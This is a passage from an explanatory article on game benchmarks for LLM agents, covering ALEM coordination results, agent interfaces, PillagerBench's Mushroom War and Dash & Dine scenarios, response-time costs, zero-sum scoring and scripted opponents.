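| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.2 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

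The average language model earned about 6% of the total reward at every level of difficulty. Tessera and colleagues suspect that most models coordinate too unreliably for the difficulty setting to affect them much. If a team rarely completes a handover in 17 steps, lowering the limit to six can reduce its reward only slightly.

GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a model that plays well but coordinates poorly. On Hard, its base score was only two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its coordination score was less than a quarter of Gemini's. It also coordinated worse than Gemma-4-31B, which scored much lower on base tasks. The two proprietary models each played only ten episodes per difficulty because of the cost, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between their coordination scores.

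All the agents struggled with strict timing. In synchronous tasks that fail when an agent tries alone, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward, and no other model earned more than 9%. They did even worse at construction, where Gemini earned 7%, no other model earned more than 2%, and the trained agents earned nothing. Construction takes many steps before any reward arrives, so a network that learns by trial and error may never find the reward, while a language model can at least read in the rules that a forge is worth building.

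Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the harness to find out what the agents relied on. Without messages between teammates, Gemini's coordination score on Hard fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their base scores changed much less. Cutting Gemini's reasoning to the lowest setting reduced its coordination score to 9.7%, and removing its scratchpad reduced it to 13.1%. Removing Gemma's scratchpad barely changed its coordination score, perhaps because Gemma mostly used it to record its current position and status, which the next prompt would supply anyway. Gemini more often used its scratchpad to plan the next few turns.

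Messages between teammates help only if the plan in them is good. In *TextCraft* (2026), a text-based strategy game, a chat channel strengthened whatever plan the teammates agreed on, even a bad one.

Mixing models did not help coordination either. Tessera and colleagues tried six teams made up of different models and compared each team's score with the average its members achieved in single-model teams. All six coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five of them did better on base tasks. The sample is small, but adding a strong model to a team apparently does not by itself make weaker ones good teammates.

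### What the scores can be compared with

Nobody has shown that a team can score close to 100% in ALEM, so a score of 6% may be less poor than it sounds. The first three rows of the table are a better guide to what is possible, although each has weaknesses.

The trained agents are neural networks that learned by playing ALEM for a billion steps. On Hard, Gemini roughly matched them without training on the game, relying on written rules and what it already knew. The 95% confidence interval for its coordination score runs from 13.5% to 21.5%. On Easy, the trained agents did better. When Tessera and colleagues extended training on Hard to three billion steps, the agents' coordination score was still rising at the end. Other researchers can check these results with alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines*, a public set of 120 trained networks covering four algorithms, three difficulties and two training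 lengths.

The scripted team follows a fixed program, like the scripted opponents in competitive benchmarks, but it has no opponent. Tessera and colleagues wrote it to check how much of the maximum reward a team could earn. The program can see things that ordinary players cannot, such as the whole map, the health of every creature and the requirements of every joint task. It chooses the actions of all three players, and if a simulation of the next step shows a player getting hurt, it looks for a better move. Otherwise, it follows the normal rules.

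The program scored 31.1% on Easy, so at least that much is possible. It scored 11.4% on Hard, but Gemini, the trained agents and the human team all scored higher with less information, so the program's score is not an upper limit. Tessera and colleagues also adjusted its priorities on the same worlds they used for the evaluation, so it might do worse on new ones.

The human team was three of the researchers, who shared a keyboard, took turns and talked as they played. They read the same rules as the language models and had no practice round, but they had helped to create the game. They played one episode on Easy and one on Hard, both in the world that the agents met in their first episode. On Easy, all three players died after 478 steps. On Hard, the team stopped after 455 steps with everyone still alive, so their score of 22.1% would probably have risen if they had continued. Gemini's episodes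 on Hard lasted about 1,100 steps on average, but it still scored less. One team in one world is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that most models' low scores are not simply due to an impossible game.

All these results come from older models. The November 2026 version of the paper still relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, from February and March of that year, and includes no Claude models. Four Gemini 4 Argon agents worked together to beat Minecraft, which suggests that newer models may coordinate better in ALEM too, but those agents had a different harness and did not face ALEM's strict timing.

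### Does ALEM test coordination or knowledge of Craftax?

Procedural generation prevents a model from memorising ALEM's maps, but much of the game's progression comes from Craftax, which has been public since 2024. A model might have learned from its training data that iron requires a stone pickaxe. Tessera and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by giving Gemma-4-31B three amounts of information on Hard.

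Gemma scored 7.1% on base tasks and 1.8% on coordination when given only a list of actions and the names of the achievements. A guide to survival, roles, crafting and progression raised the base score to 10.1%, but coordination stayed low, at 0.7%. Tessera and colleagues then added the rules for joint tasks and cues during play, such as how many agents a nearby tree needs or how many steps remain to complete a handover. Coordination rose to 8.8%, but the base score fell back to 7.3%, possibly because joint tasks left less time for everything else.

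Knowing how to progress through Craftax does not by itself explain Gemma's coordination score, because Gemma already had the rules for doing so when it scored 0.7%. Familiarity with Craftax may still have raised the base score in all three conditions. To test that, researchers would need to change the familiar rules, for example by making iron require a different tool, and see whether the score falls.

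Gemma also received the rules and the cues together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. If it was mainly the cues, the 8.8% measures how well Gemma follows prompts about where and when to cooperate, more than its ability to notice such opportunities unprompted. Gemma is only one of the 13 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which coordinated twice as well, might have worked out more of the joint tasks without help. ALEM's code and records of agents playing it are also now public, so they could end up in the training data of newer models.

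## How the model sees, acts and keeps up with the game

Harness designers must decide what to tell the model, such as ALEM's cues for joint tasks, and which parts of playing to do for it. Most Minecraft benchmarks use one of three interfaces: screen images with a keyboard and mouse, written descriptions with a list of actions, or programs written for Mineflayer. The same goal can test quite different abilities depending on the interface.

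### Three interfaces

Some agents play much as a person does. The agent in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) receives first-person images that include the health bar and item slots. It acts 20 times a second, using 20 buttons and small mouse movements, which turn the player's head or, in a menu, move the cursor. To chop wood, the agent must recognise a tree, walk up to it, aim at the trunk and hold the button down until the block breaks. This interface leaves out less of the game than the others do, but failures are harder to interpret, since an agent with a sound plan may score zero because it keeps missing the tree.

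A harness can keep the images and simplify the controls. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one small model to play Minecraft by sending raw keyboard and mouse commands, picking out a target in the image, or naming a movement. On tasks outside the training set, naming movements worked best for mining (41.5% success, against 28.9% with raw commands). Picking out targets worked best for fighting, though only by a few points, and raw commands worked best for crafting, where the cursor has to land on the right slot. A version that chose the kind of action at each step averaged 49.1% over all tasks, compared with 42.4% for the best fixed kind. A benchmark of mostly crafting tasks would therefore favour a different interface from one of mostly mining tasks.

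ALEM and MineCollab give the model written descriptions, so it doesn't have to interpret images, and a list of actions, which removes most of the need to aim and steer. The model still has to decide what to do next and keep to the list. Weaker models sometimes propose actions that aren't on it. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.3% of the actions GLM-4.6V proposed were invalid. Invalid actions include a call to craft a workbench when the list contains no such command.

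Giving the controls readable names makes little difference by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had five models play 34 browser games, including a Minecraft clone, once with raw keyboard and mouse commands and once with named actions such as "move forward". The models saw screenshots both times. No model's success rate changed by more than 1.2 percentage points, about as much as scores varied when the researchers repeated the same test. Both versions allowed only one command per reply, so the names saved the models very little work. MineCollab's commands save much more, because one command can cover several steps.

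Writing code lets the model do even more. A program can use Mineflayer to read the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and to make the player walk somewhere, dig, craft or attack. An add-on plans routes around obstacles. The model can combine these commands with loops and conditions, so one reply can control the player for a long time. When Faldor and colleagues had Gemini agents play the full game this way, the median program ran for 33.5 seconds.

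When a model acts by writing code, the benchmark tests its programming rather than its ability to see, aim or find its way around a wall. Of the Gemini agents' programs, 22% ended in an error. A program can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In one PillagerBench match, the code for a player called Blink looked for sweet berries in the player's inventory instead of in the arena. It found none, so Blink went to dig potatoes, even though the berry bushes were visible on the screen.

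How much code makes easier also depends on what it may look up, which Mohan Doss and colleagues restrict.

### PillagerBench's interface

Each PillagerBench team has two players, each with its own Mineflayer process. The benchmark comes with two scenarios: Mushroom War, in which teams harvest mushrooms, and Dash & Dine, in which they grow and prepare food.

An agent receives a description of the scenario and a running list of events. Some events are chat messages, which include feedback from the game. The others are observations, which the harness records after each action. An observation covers:

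- nearby blocks, and nearby mobs with their distances
- the player's inventory, and the contents of any chest the player has used
- the player's health, hunger, equipment, position, speed and direction
- the type of landscape, the time of day and the time elapsed

The agent's code can call Mineflayer directly or use control primitives, which Schipper and colleagues sort into ten groups.

| Control primitive | What it does | Scenario |
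|---|---|---|
| mineBlock | Breaks blocks and picks up what drops | Both |
| placeItem | Places blocks | Both |
| killMob | Attacks mobs or other players | Both |
| giveToPlayer | Drops items for another player | Both |
| multiAgent | Sends signals to other agents or waits for them | Both |
| mineflayer | Runs basic Mineflayer functions | Both |
| craftItem | Makes items from materials | Dash & Dine |
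| smeltItem | Uses a furnace | Dash & Dine |
| farm | Plants, harvests or destroys crops | Dash & Dine |
| useChest | Takes items from a chest or stores them | Dash & Dine |

Whenever a player uses a control primitive, the chat shows a message about it that the other team can read. TactiCrafter, the team of LLM agents that Schipper and colleagues built for the benchmark, infers its opponents' tactics entirely from their chat messages. This is easier than watching two players move around a farm and inferring what they intend to cook. Reading the chat tests whether a model can interpret a log of actions, which is only part of understanding an opponent.

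A match has three phases. Before play, the agents learn which team they are on and how the arena looks at the start, and TactiCrafter writes a short plan for the team and a first program for each player. During the two minutes of play, agents can act and observe as often as they like. Afterwards, they can study the record of the match, and TactiCrafter updates its notes on which actions produce which items and its guess about the other team's tactics. The agents' software keeps running between matches, so these notes carry over to the next one.

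### One action from start to finish

Suppose that TactiCrafter's plan for Mushroom War tells a player to clear slime blocks. Before the match, the model receives the plan, the description of the scenario and an explanation of the control primitives. It writes a program containing this line:

`mineBlock(bot, 'slime_block', 3);`

Here `bot` is the player, and 3 is the maximum number of blocks to mine. When the match begins, PillagerBench runs the program through the player's Mineflayer process. The function mines up to three slime blocks and collects the drops. All four players share the world, so once one player breaks a block, it is gone for the others. A chat message then gives the number of blocks actually mined, and the next observation shows the collected blocks in the player's inventory.

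If the program stops, TactiCrafter first uses a separate prompt to have the model criticise how well the player is following the team's plan. It then revises the program much as Voyager does, using error messages and feedback from the game.

Often, though, the model has nothing more to do during the match. Its programs commonly contain an endless loop that repeats the same few actions, so the first program can last the full two minutes. Players running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used an average of only 1.51 programs per match. An LLM team therefore resembles its scripted opponents, which also run JavaScript through Mineflayer. The main difference is that the model writes its script just before the match and can replace it if it fails.

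### What a slow reply costs

Minecraft keeps running while the model thinks, unlike a turn-based game. As the model writes a new program, its player stands still, the other team keeps collecting points, and the observation the program is based on gets older. The score therefore depends partly on the model's speed, as in TickingCollabBench's real-time tests.

Schipper and colleagues estimate the lost time with a simple formula:

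$$\text{expected idle time}=T\,(I-1)$$

$T$ is the model's mean response time and $I$ is the average number of times it generates code per match. The formula subtracts 1 because the model writes the first program before the clock starts. The table compares TactiCrafter running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and on OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures are now of historical interest.

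| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Points per match | 12.10 | 7.91 |
| Points denied to the other team | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| Win rate | 40% | 36% |
| Length of reply (tokens) | 731 | 2,805 |
| Mean response time | 5.36 s | 25.45 s |
| Programs per match | 1.51 | 1.37 |
| Expected idle time | 2.7 s | 9.4 s |

The difference in idle time is too small to explain the difference in points. By this estimate, o3-mini's players were active for 110.6 seconds of the 120-second match and Gemini's for 117.3. If points come in at a steady rate, the extra waiting would reduce Gemini's 12.10 points to about 11.4, which closes only a sixth of the gap to o3-mini's 7.91. For waiting to explain the whole gap, o3-mini would have needed nearly two minutes for each new program.

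The estimate is rough. $T$ is an average over everything TactiCrafter asks the model to do, including writing plans and notes between matches, and writing code may take longer than the average reply. A player may also have to wait for two replies, the criticism and then the new program. If this doubled both models' idle time, it would explain about a third of the gap. Teams also don't score at a steady rate, especially in Dash & Dine, where they have to complete several steps before scoring at all. Players sometimes stand idle for reasons the formula omits. In one match between two TactiCrafter teams, both wasted time waiting for signals from teammates.

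A better explanation, which Schipper and colleagues give, is that o3-mini's players put more effort into sabotage while they were active, and this lowered their own score. They denied the other team 1.44 more points than Gemini's players did but collected 4.19 fewer. Speed doesn't explain the top of the ranking either. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, with 13.05 points, although it responded more slowly than Gemini.

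A slow model also did best in a different competitive game. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game while a model thinks, then moves the clock forward by the time it took. This cut the number of actions per player from about 42 to 18 per game. GPT-5.5 needed about 16 seconds per decision, compared with four to seven for the other models, and still had the highest win rate.

### Pausing the clock

Many benchmarks avoid the problem by pausing the game during every reply. Ouyang and colleagues do this in GameWorld's main test so that its scores reflect a model's decisions and not its speed. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) argues that such scores may not predict how well a model plays when the game keeps moving. Without a pause, Mario keeps walking towards an enemy while the model thinks about jumping. *GPTNT* (2026), which has models defuse a bomb together, supports both a running clock and one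 that stops during replies.

Another drawback of a running clock is that it also measures the speed of the computers running the model. Schipper and colleagues got GPT-4o's replies directly from OpenAI and those of the other two models through a reseller, OpenRouter. They note that response times vary a lot between providers, so the same model could have a different idle time with another provider. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this by converting reply length into game time at the same rate for every model. Long reasoning still uses game time, but a faster server gives no advantage. That makes comparisons fairer, although someone choosing a model for a live game would also want to know its actual speed.

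### How much the harness changes a score

Code can reduce the harm from slow replies because the program keeps playing while the model is idle. In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 120 browser games, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in two harnesses that showed it screenshots. VISTA, an earlier harness, allowed one action per reply, and a typical reply took about six seconds. The AutoPILOT harness also let the model send a prepared sequence of actions or write a short program that read the screen and acted about every 0.4 seconds.

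| GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate | Clock paused | Clock running |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% |

VISTA's score fell by 17.8 points when the clock kept running, while AutoPILOT's fell by only 4.5. The gap between them was widest in the 40 games where standing still is dangerous, with AutoPILOT scoring 62.5% and VISTA 16.7%. The harness could make up for a weaker model, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 39.2% in AutoPILOT, slightly more than GPT-6.1 Sol in VISTA.

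Zhao and colleagues also removed the two new tools but kept AutoPILOT's longer instructions and its reminders of the remaining budget. Success fell to 45.8%, so most of the gain came from the tools. Part of VISTA's disadvantage came from the limit of 100 replies per episode, which allowed VISTA at most 100 actions, while AutoPILOT averaged 681. With 300 replies each, VISTA reached 55.0% and AutoPILOT 71.7%, which roughly halved the gap.

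PillagerBench players already have the kind of program that helped AutoPILOT most. This is probably why o3-mini could take 25 seconds per reply and still spend less than a tenth of the match waiting. With one action per reply, it would have taken about five actions in two minutes.

*RUIBench* (2026) found that writing code helps some models control simulated robots, but not all. Writing programs raised the average success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 64.0% to 75.0%. OpenAI's Codex gained only 2.7 points because it usually wrote programs with a single action. A smaller model's success rate fell from 29.6% to 25.1%. A benchmark that accepts only code, such as PillagerBench, therefore favours models that are good at planning several steps in one program.

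Code helps less when a game leaves plenty of time to think. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), ten models solved 92 of 160 puzzle objectives when they could run code and 84 when they could only use the screen. But code can still change which ability a game tests. In one maze game, GPT-5.6 Sol without code needed 47 to 84 replies per level and ran out of time on the tenth. With code, it finished all ten levels, and it copied out most of the mazes and had a program search for the solution instead of solving them itself.

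Smaller additions to a harness have less certain effects. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), agents with written notes on useful skills won 18 of 30 games and agents without them won 7 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. *AutoHarness* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash automatically generated helper code for 16 text games. The model's score rose in nine games, stayed the same in six and fell in one. On the number puzzle 2048, the helper code raised the score from 0.215 to 0.308. A generated program that played the whole game without calling the model scored 0.912.

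## How scenario rules turn an open world into a scored match

A PillagerBench agent can write programs that do almost anything Mineflayer allows, but each scenario's rules award points for only a few actions. Players score by collecting mushrooms in Mushroom War and by handing over food in Dash & Dine. Schipper and colleagues designed Mushroom War to test how well two players divide up work, and Dash & Dine to test planning, handling tasks that depend on one another, and adapting to opponents.

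### The match

Both scenarios put a red team of two players, Ryn and Raze, against a blue team, Byte and Blink, though the software supports more and larger teams. Matches last two minutes, and a team usually plays five in a row against the same opponent. An LLM team keeps its notes from one match to the next, so the later matches also test whether it learns from experience.

PillagerBench starts its own Minecraft server and runs matches there in prepared arenas. A configuration file lists the scenarios, the number of matches and the system that controls each team, so other researchers can run the same test. They can also run it in Docker, which packages a program with the system software it needs so that it works the same way on different computers. The benchmark uses a single version of Minecraft, 1.19.4 according to Schipper and colleagues. A fixed version matters because updates can change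 the game's numbers. For example, version 1.8 changed how much hunger a carrot relieves, according to the Minecraft Wiki.

All this makes the set-up repeatable, but not the match. Plants grow after random delays and some blocks drop random amounts of items, so a team can repeat its plan exactly and get a different score, unlike in Crafter.

A match lasts two minutes, a tenth of a Minecraft day, so it leaves out the usual cycle of working by day and sheltering at night. The prepared arena also removes the search for materials. Because the match is so short, small inefficiencies show up in the score. A player who spends ten seconds walking to the wrong farm loses a twelfth of the match, whereas the same mistake would hardly matter in the full game.

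### Mushroom War

Each team has its own area with three small mushrooms and three patches of slime, each made of four blocks, so the team starts with 12 mushroom blocks and 12 slime blocks. Breaking a mushroom block yields zero, one or two mushrooms, each worth one point.

The 12 mushroom blocks would soon run out if they didn't grow back. They grow back after a random delay, but only if seven or fewer slime blocks remain in the team's area. The team therefore has to remove at least five slime blocks before any mushroom block can return. Slime blocks also reappear after a random delay, so someone has to keep removing them.

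Ordinary Minecraft has no such link between slime and mushrooms, so memorising the Minecraft wiki doesn't help a model here. The model has to work from the scenario description, which covers most of what an agent needs but leaves some details to discover through play.

Suppose Ryn removes slime while Raze harvests:

1. Raze starts breaking mushroom blocks, which earns points immediately. Ryn clears the first patch of slime. Eight slime blocks remain, so nothing can grow back yet.
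2. Ryn removes a fifth slime block. Seven remain, and the mushroom blocks that Raze has broken can start to return.
3. Two slime blocks reappear, which makes nine. Regrowth stops until Ryn has removed two more.
4. Raze runs out of mushroom blocks and helps Ryn with the slime instead of standing idle. When mushroom blocks return, Raze goes back to harvesting.

The two jobs overlap best when one player harvests mushrooms and the other removes slime. If both harvested first, they would clear the 12 mushroom blocks sooner, but would then have to remove five slime blocks and wait before they could score again. If both started with the slime, nobody would score while the 12 mushroom blocks were ready to harvest. Players doing the same job also need to choose different targets, because two players breaking one block get only one block's worth of mushrooms.

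The rules reward this division of labour but don't require it. Either player can do either job, and one player could do both in turn. In Craftax-Coop, by contrast, only the miner can make a pickaxe. A simple program can keep to the same division for the whole two minutes, so Mushroom War mainly tests whether a model finds a good arrangement before the match and writes code that carries it out efficiently. Teams have much less reason to rethink their arrangement during play.

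Only mushrooms from a team's own area count toward its score, so players can enter the other team's area and interfere, but they cannot steal points there. This makes attacks simpler than in ordinary Minecraft, where a raider keeps whatever they pick up. It also means that sabotage can help the other team. When a player breaks the other team's mushroom blocks, any mushrooms that drop land in that team's area, where its players may collect them. Schipper and colleagues say this is why even the do-nothing opponent finishes with some points.

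The random yield makes luck important. *Mushroom Block*, a wiki page about the ordinary game, puts the chance of getting no mushrooms from a block at about 78%, with 11% chances of getting one and of getting two. That averages one mushroom for every three blocks. If PillagerBench keeps these odds, the 12 starting blocks yield four points on average and nothing about one time in 20, so a team needs regrowth to reach a high score.

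Under the same odds, a team that breaks 45 blocks in a match averages 15 points, and one that breaks 36 averages 12. The slower team would win more than a quarter of the matches between them, so a single result is weak evidence of which team divided its work better.

### Dash & Dine

The second scenario gives both teams an arena with eight small farms growing different crops. It also provides chickens, a cow, crafting tables, three fueled furnaces, bowls, buckets, gold nuggets and a hoe. The players gather ingredients, make food from them and hand it to the character who is their team's waiter.

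Because the scenario supplies the equipment, players skip most of the steps Minecraft normally requires to make it, such as digging stone for a furnace or finding iron for a bucket. They can spend the whole match choosing recipes and carrying them out, which is what the scenario is supposed to test.

#### Faster crops

Crops in ordinary Minecraft grow too slowly for a two-minute match. Twenty times a second, the game picks blocks at random from each cube of 4,096 blocks, and a crop that it picks may grow a little. The Minecraft Wiki calls this a random tick. The game normally picks three blocks per cube, so a given block is picked about every 68 seconds on average. Dash & Dine raises the number to 200, which cuts the average to about one second and gives a plant roughly 117 chances to grow during a match instead of fewer than two.

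This lets players harvest the same farm several times, but farming no longer takes its usual patience. It can also make the furnaces a recipe's bottleneck. A furnace still needs ten seconds per item, which is trivial in ordinary Minecraft compared with the time a potato takes to grow. In Dash & Dine, a whole field grows at once while each furnace bakes one potato at a time, so the three furnaces can bake at most 36 potatoes in two minutes.

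Fast crop growth only helps a team that replants. In one match between two TactiCrafter teams, both blue players dug up potatoes without replanting any, which effectively destroyed the crop. Ryn, on the red team, kept replanting carrots and harvesting them again. This was one of several reasons red won by 26 points.

#### What a meal is worth

In Dash & Dine, the points for a food depend on its saturation. In the ordinary game, saturation is a hidden reserve that a player uses up before the visible hunger bar starts to fall. Players in Dash & Dine don't cook to keep themselves alive, so saturation matters only for scoring.

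Schipper and colleagues write that foods give more points if they are more complex and take more resources to make, such as pumpkin pie. Saturation values in the ordinary game follow that pattern only loosely. The table lists the work each food takes alongside its saturation value from the Minecraft Wiki for the Java edition, which Mineflayer controls.

| Food | What the players do | Furnace time | Saturation |
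|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet berries | Pick and deliver | None | 0.4 |
| Carrot | Harvest, replant and deliver | None | 3.6 |
| Golden carrot | Harvest and replant carrots, craft with gold nuggets, deliver | None | 14.4 |
| Baked potato | Harvest, replant, bake and deliver | 10 s each | 6.0 |
| Pumpkin pie | Get a pumpkin, an egg and sugar cane; make sugar, then the pie; deliver | None | 4.8 |
| Whole cake | Get wheat, an egg, milk and sugar cane; make sugar, then the cake; deliver | None | 2.8 |

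By these values, a pumpkin pie is worth only a third more than a carrot. The carrot comes from one farm and needs no crafting, while the pie needs three ingredients from different sources and two rounds of crafting. Turning the carrot into a golden carrot takes one round of crafting and quadruples its value. Baking a potato raises its value tenfold from a raw saturation of 0.6, and the player can do something else while it bakes. A model needs to estimate how many points each recipe earns per second of a player's time, including the walk between farms, because it would do badly if it simply picked the most elaborate recipe.

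The benchmark may not use exactly these values. Schipper and colleagues describe the saturation of sweet berries as decent, although 0.4 is among the lowest in the game. They divide Dash & Dine scores by ten in their results to bring them closer to scores in Mushroom War. In one match, Blink's berry picking earned 18 points, or 180 before the division. At 0.4 points each, that would take 450 berries in two minutes, or almost four a second. Berries are probably worth more in Dash & Dine than in the ordinary game.

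Complicated recipes also take longer to produce their first points. Schipper and colleagues found that teams took much longer to start scoring in Dash & Dine than in Mushroom War, and longest when they made foods such as cake, beetroot soup or baked potatoes. A slow start uses up a large part of a two-minute match, so the time limit favours simple food whatever the prices are.

#### Three kinds of food

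A team can score with only three types of food, a limit that ordinary Minecraft doesn't have. If it hands in berries, melon and a raw potato first, it gets nothing for golden carrots later. This tests whether a model plans ahead, since a player who delivers whatever is ripe may use up a slot that a better food could have filled. The limit applies to the whole team, so the two players also have to agree on their choices.

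The best choice depends on the other team, because both teams share the arena and either can harvest or destroy a crop that the other relies on. The timing of such an attack matters as much as the target. In another match between two TactiCrafter teams, the red team's Raze destroyed the potatoes, but Byte had already harvested enough to bake and deliver eight. Raze also left the berry bushes alone, and those were earning blue most of its points. In the next match, red had Raze destroy the bushes. Dash & Dine gives teams more reason to make such corrections than Mushroom War, where a team can follow much the same routine against any opponent.

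### The zero-sum model

Schipper and colleagues describe both scenarios as zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. If teams A and B score $P_A$ and $P_B$ points, their utilities (the quantities they try to maximise) are

$$U_A=P_A-P_B,\qquad U_B=P_B-P_A$$

The two teams' utilities always add up to zero. Teammates share a single utility, so they have no reason to compete with each other. In the model, both teams act at the same time, neither knows everything about the other's situation, and chance plays a part.

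Under this model, denying the other team a point is worth as much as scoring one. Suppose a player has ten seconds and can either collect three points or destroy crops that would have earned the opponents four. Destroying the crops is better by one point. Sabotage is therefore a normal part of good play, and an agent that only farms may be making a mistake.

The theory also describes what perfect play would look like. At a Nash equilibrium, neither team can improve its expected result by changing its strategy alone. For a zero-sum game, this leads to the condition

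$$\max_{a}\,\min_{b}\,\mathbb{E}[P_A-P_B]\;=\;\min_{b}\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[P_A-P_B]$$

where $a$ is team A's strategy, $b$ is team B's, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance events. The left side is the best margin that A can guarantee itself whatever B does. The right side is the lowest margin to which B can hold A. In general, the two are equal only if teams may choose among their plans at random. A team that always relies on berries invites the other to destroy the bushes, just as someone who always plays rock loses to paper. Schipper and colleagues do not calculate an equilibrium for either scenario, so the formula gives no target score for an agent to reach.

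PillagerBench reports both the difference in points and a team's own points, but only the difference fits the zero-sum model. The total number of points in a match isn't fixed, and both teams could score more if they left each other's crops alone. A truce would therefore make sense for agents that cared only about their own totals, but under the zero-sum model, a team gains nothing from a truce that helps both sides equally. The two measures can also rank performances differently. A 6–1 win has a larger margin than a 20–18 win, but the team that won 20–18 scored more than three times as many points.

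The scenario rules set yet another goal. In Dash & Dine, a team's goal is to have more points than its opponent when time runs out, by any margin. Suppose a team that is four points ahead near the end could either play safe and win by four, or try a plan with a 60% chance of winning by 12 and a 40% chance of losing by two. The risky plan has the higher expected margin, at 6.4 points, so an agent that maximises the utility in the model should choose it. An agent that follows the stated goal should play safe, because that guarantees the win.

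The model also covers only one match at a time, while the agents play a series of five and remember earlier matches. A team could spend part of the first match trying out recipes or finding out how quickly different crops return, then use that knowledge in the other four. This would hurt its result in the first match, even if it was the right decision for the series.

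## How scripted opponents are built and how they behave

A scripted opponent plays by rules that somebody wrote before the match. It can react to the game, for example by harvesting when a crop is ripe and doing another job when it isn't. But it doesn't learn, so a trick that beats it once will probably keep working.

Benchmark designers use scripts mostly for practical reasons. In a full PillagerBench run, an agent plays five matches against each of ten scripted opponents, and researchers repeat this three times, for a total of 150 matches or five hours of play. Human opponents would have to play all five hours for every agent tested, and they would probably improve or get tired along the way. Another team of LLM agents would always be available but would cost money. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the models controlling one side cost an average of $3.71 per game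 of StarCraft II. A script costs almost nothing to run, every agent faces the same program, and anyone with the code can see why the script made a particular move.

Some benchmarks use Minecraft's own mobs as opponents. Others use the computer player that comes with a strategy game. Still others, such as PillagerBench, use a program written for one scenario.

### Mobs

Each mob in Minecraft has a list of goals in order of priority. Many times a second, the game checks which goals the mob can pursue and favours the one with the highest priority. A zombie wanders when it has nobody to attack, but if it sees a player within about 35 blocks, it walks towards them and hits them once it is close enough.

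A creeper approaches in much the same way, but from at most 16 blocks away. At about three blocks it stops, hisses and explodes a second and a half later. If the player gets more than seven blocks away or out of sight in that time, the countdown reverses and the creeper starts chasing again. A walking player covers about six blocks in a second and a half, so backing away at once is usually enough. Creepers also run from cats. This takes priority over chasing a player but not over exploding, so a cat does not help once the countdown has started.

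A typical combat task puts a mob near the player, supplies weapons and counts a success when the mob dies. This tests aim and timing if the agent uses a keyboard and mouse. A Mineflayer agent can call a function such as PillagerBench's killMob to handle much of the fight, so the model decides little more than whether to attack. Mobs require more planning when they come in groups or interrupt another task, as they did while the Gemini agents were trying to beat the game.

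Even opponents simpler than a zombie can hinder an agent. In *BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), language models drove a tank towards a base, first alone and then among computer-controlled tanks that moved and fired at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got nearly as far with the other tanks around as without them, but GPT-3.5 Turbo got only about half as far. In the stages with rival teams, the opponent was a small language model, Yi-1.5-9B. Like a script, it was the same for every model tested, but its behaviour didn't come from rules that people could read.

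### Computer players with difficulty levels

Many strategy games include a computer player so that people can play alone. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds bases and an army, and tries to destroy the other side. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists ten difficulty levels for the game's computer player, from Very Easy at Level 1 to Elite at Level 7, followed by Cheat Vision, Cheat Money and Cheat Insane. The top levels are harder partly because the computer player has an unfair advantage. At Level 8, for example, it can see parts of the map that an ordinary player couldn't.

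The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), from 2019, tests neural networks that learn by playing, using small battles without bases or resources. Each network controls one soldier or vehicle and has to cooperate with the others against a group controlled by the game's built-in scripted player.

TextStarCraft II (2024) lets language models play full games of StarCraft II. It describes the game in words, and the model chooses high-level orders such as training a unit or constructing a building. Prepared scripts carry out the details, which makes the game simpler, as *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) points out. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games at Level 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won about 8% at Level 6. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) equates Level 5 roughly with an entry-level human player and Level 6 with an above-average one.

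Wu and Hu first presented their own agent, EpicStar, at a workshop in 2025. It looks up similar moments in games that a script won and reuses what the script did. The script had played 20 games at Levels 6 and 7, and EpicStar used moments from five of its wins. EpicStar won 75% of its games at Level 5 with GPT-4 Turbo. Its best win rate at Level 6 was 30%, with GPT-4o mini.

An opponent's difficulty depends on its style as well as its level. StarCraft II's computer player has several styles, and EpicStar played eight games against each of five at Level 6, winning 30% overall. It won three games against the "power" style and one each against "rush", which attacks early, and "timing", which attacks at a planned moment. The overall result implies that it won seven of the 16 games against the other two styles, which concentrate on the economy and on aircraft. Eight games per style is a small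 sample, but the overall win rate depends on how often each style appears. Style also affects what an agent learns. In the strategy game Red Alert, *STRATA* (2026) trained agents against opponents called Rush and Turtle, and the agents developed different long-term preferences.

Newer agents have beaten the scripted opponent at the highest level where it doesn't cheat. In August 2025, *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* reported that a seven-billion-parameter model, trained further for the game, won about as often at Level 7 (73% of games) as at Level 6 (71%).

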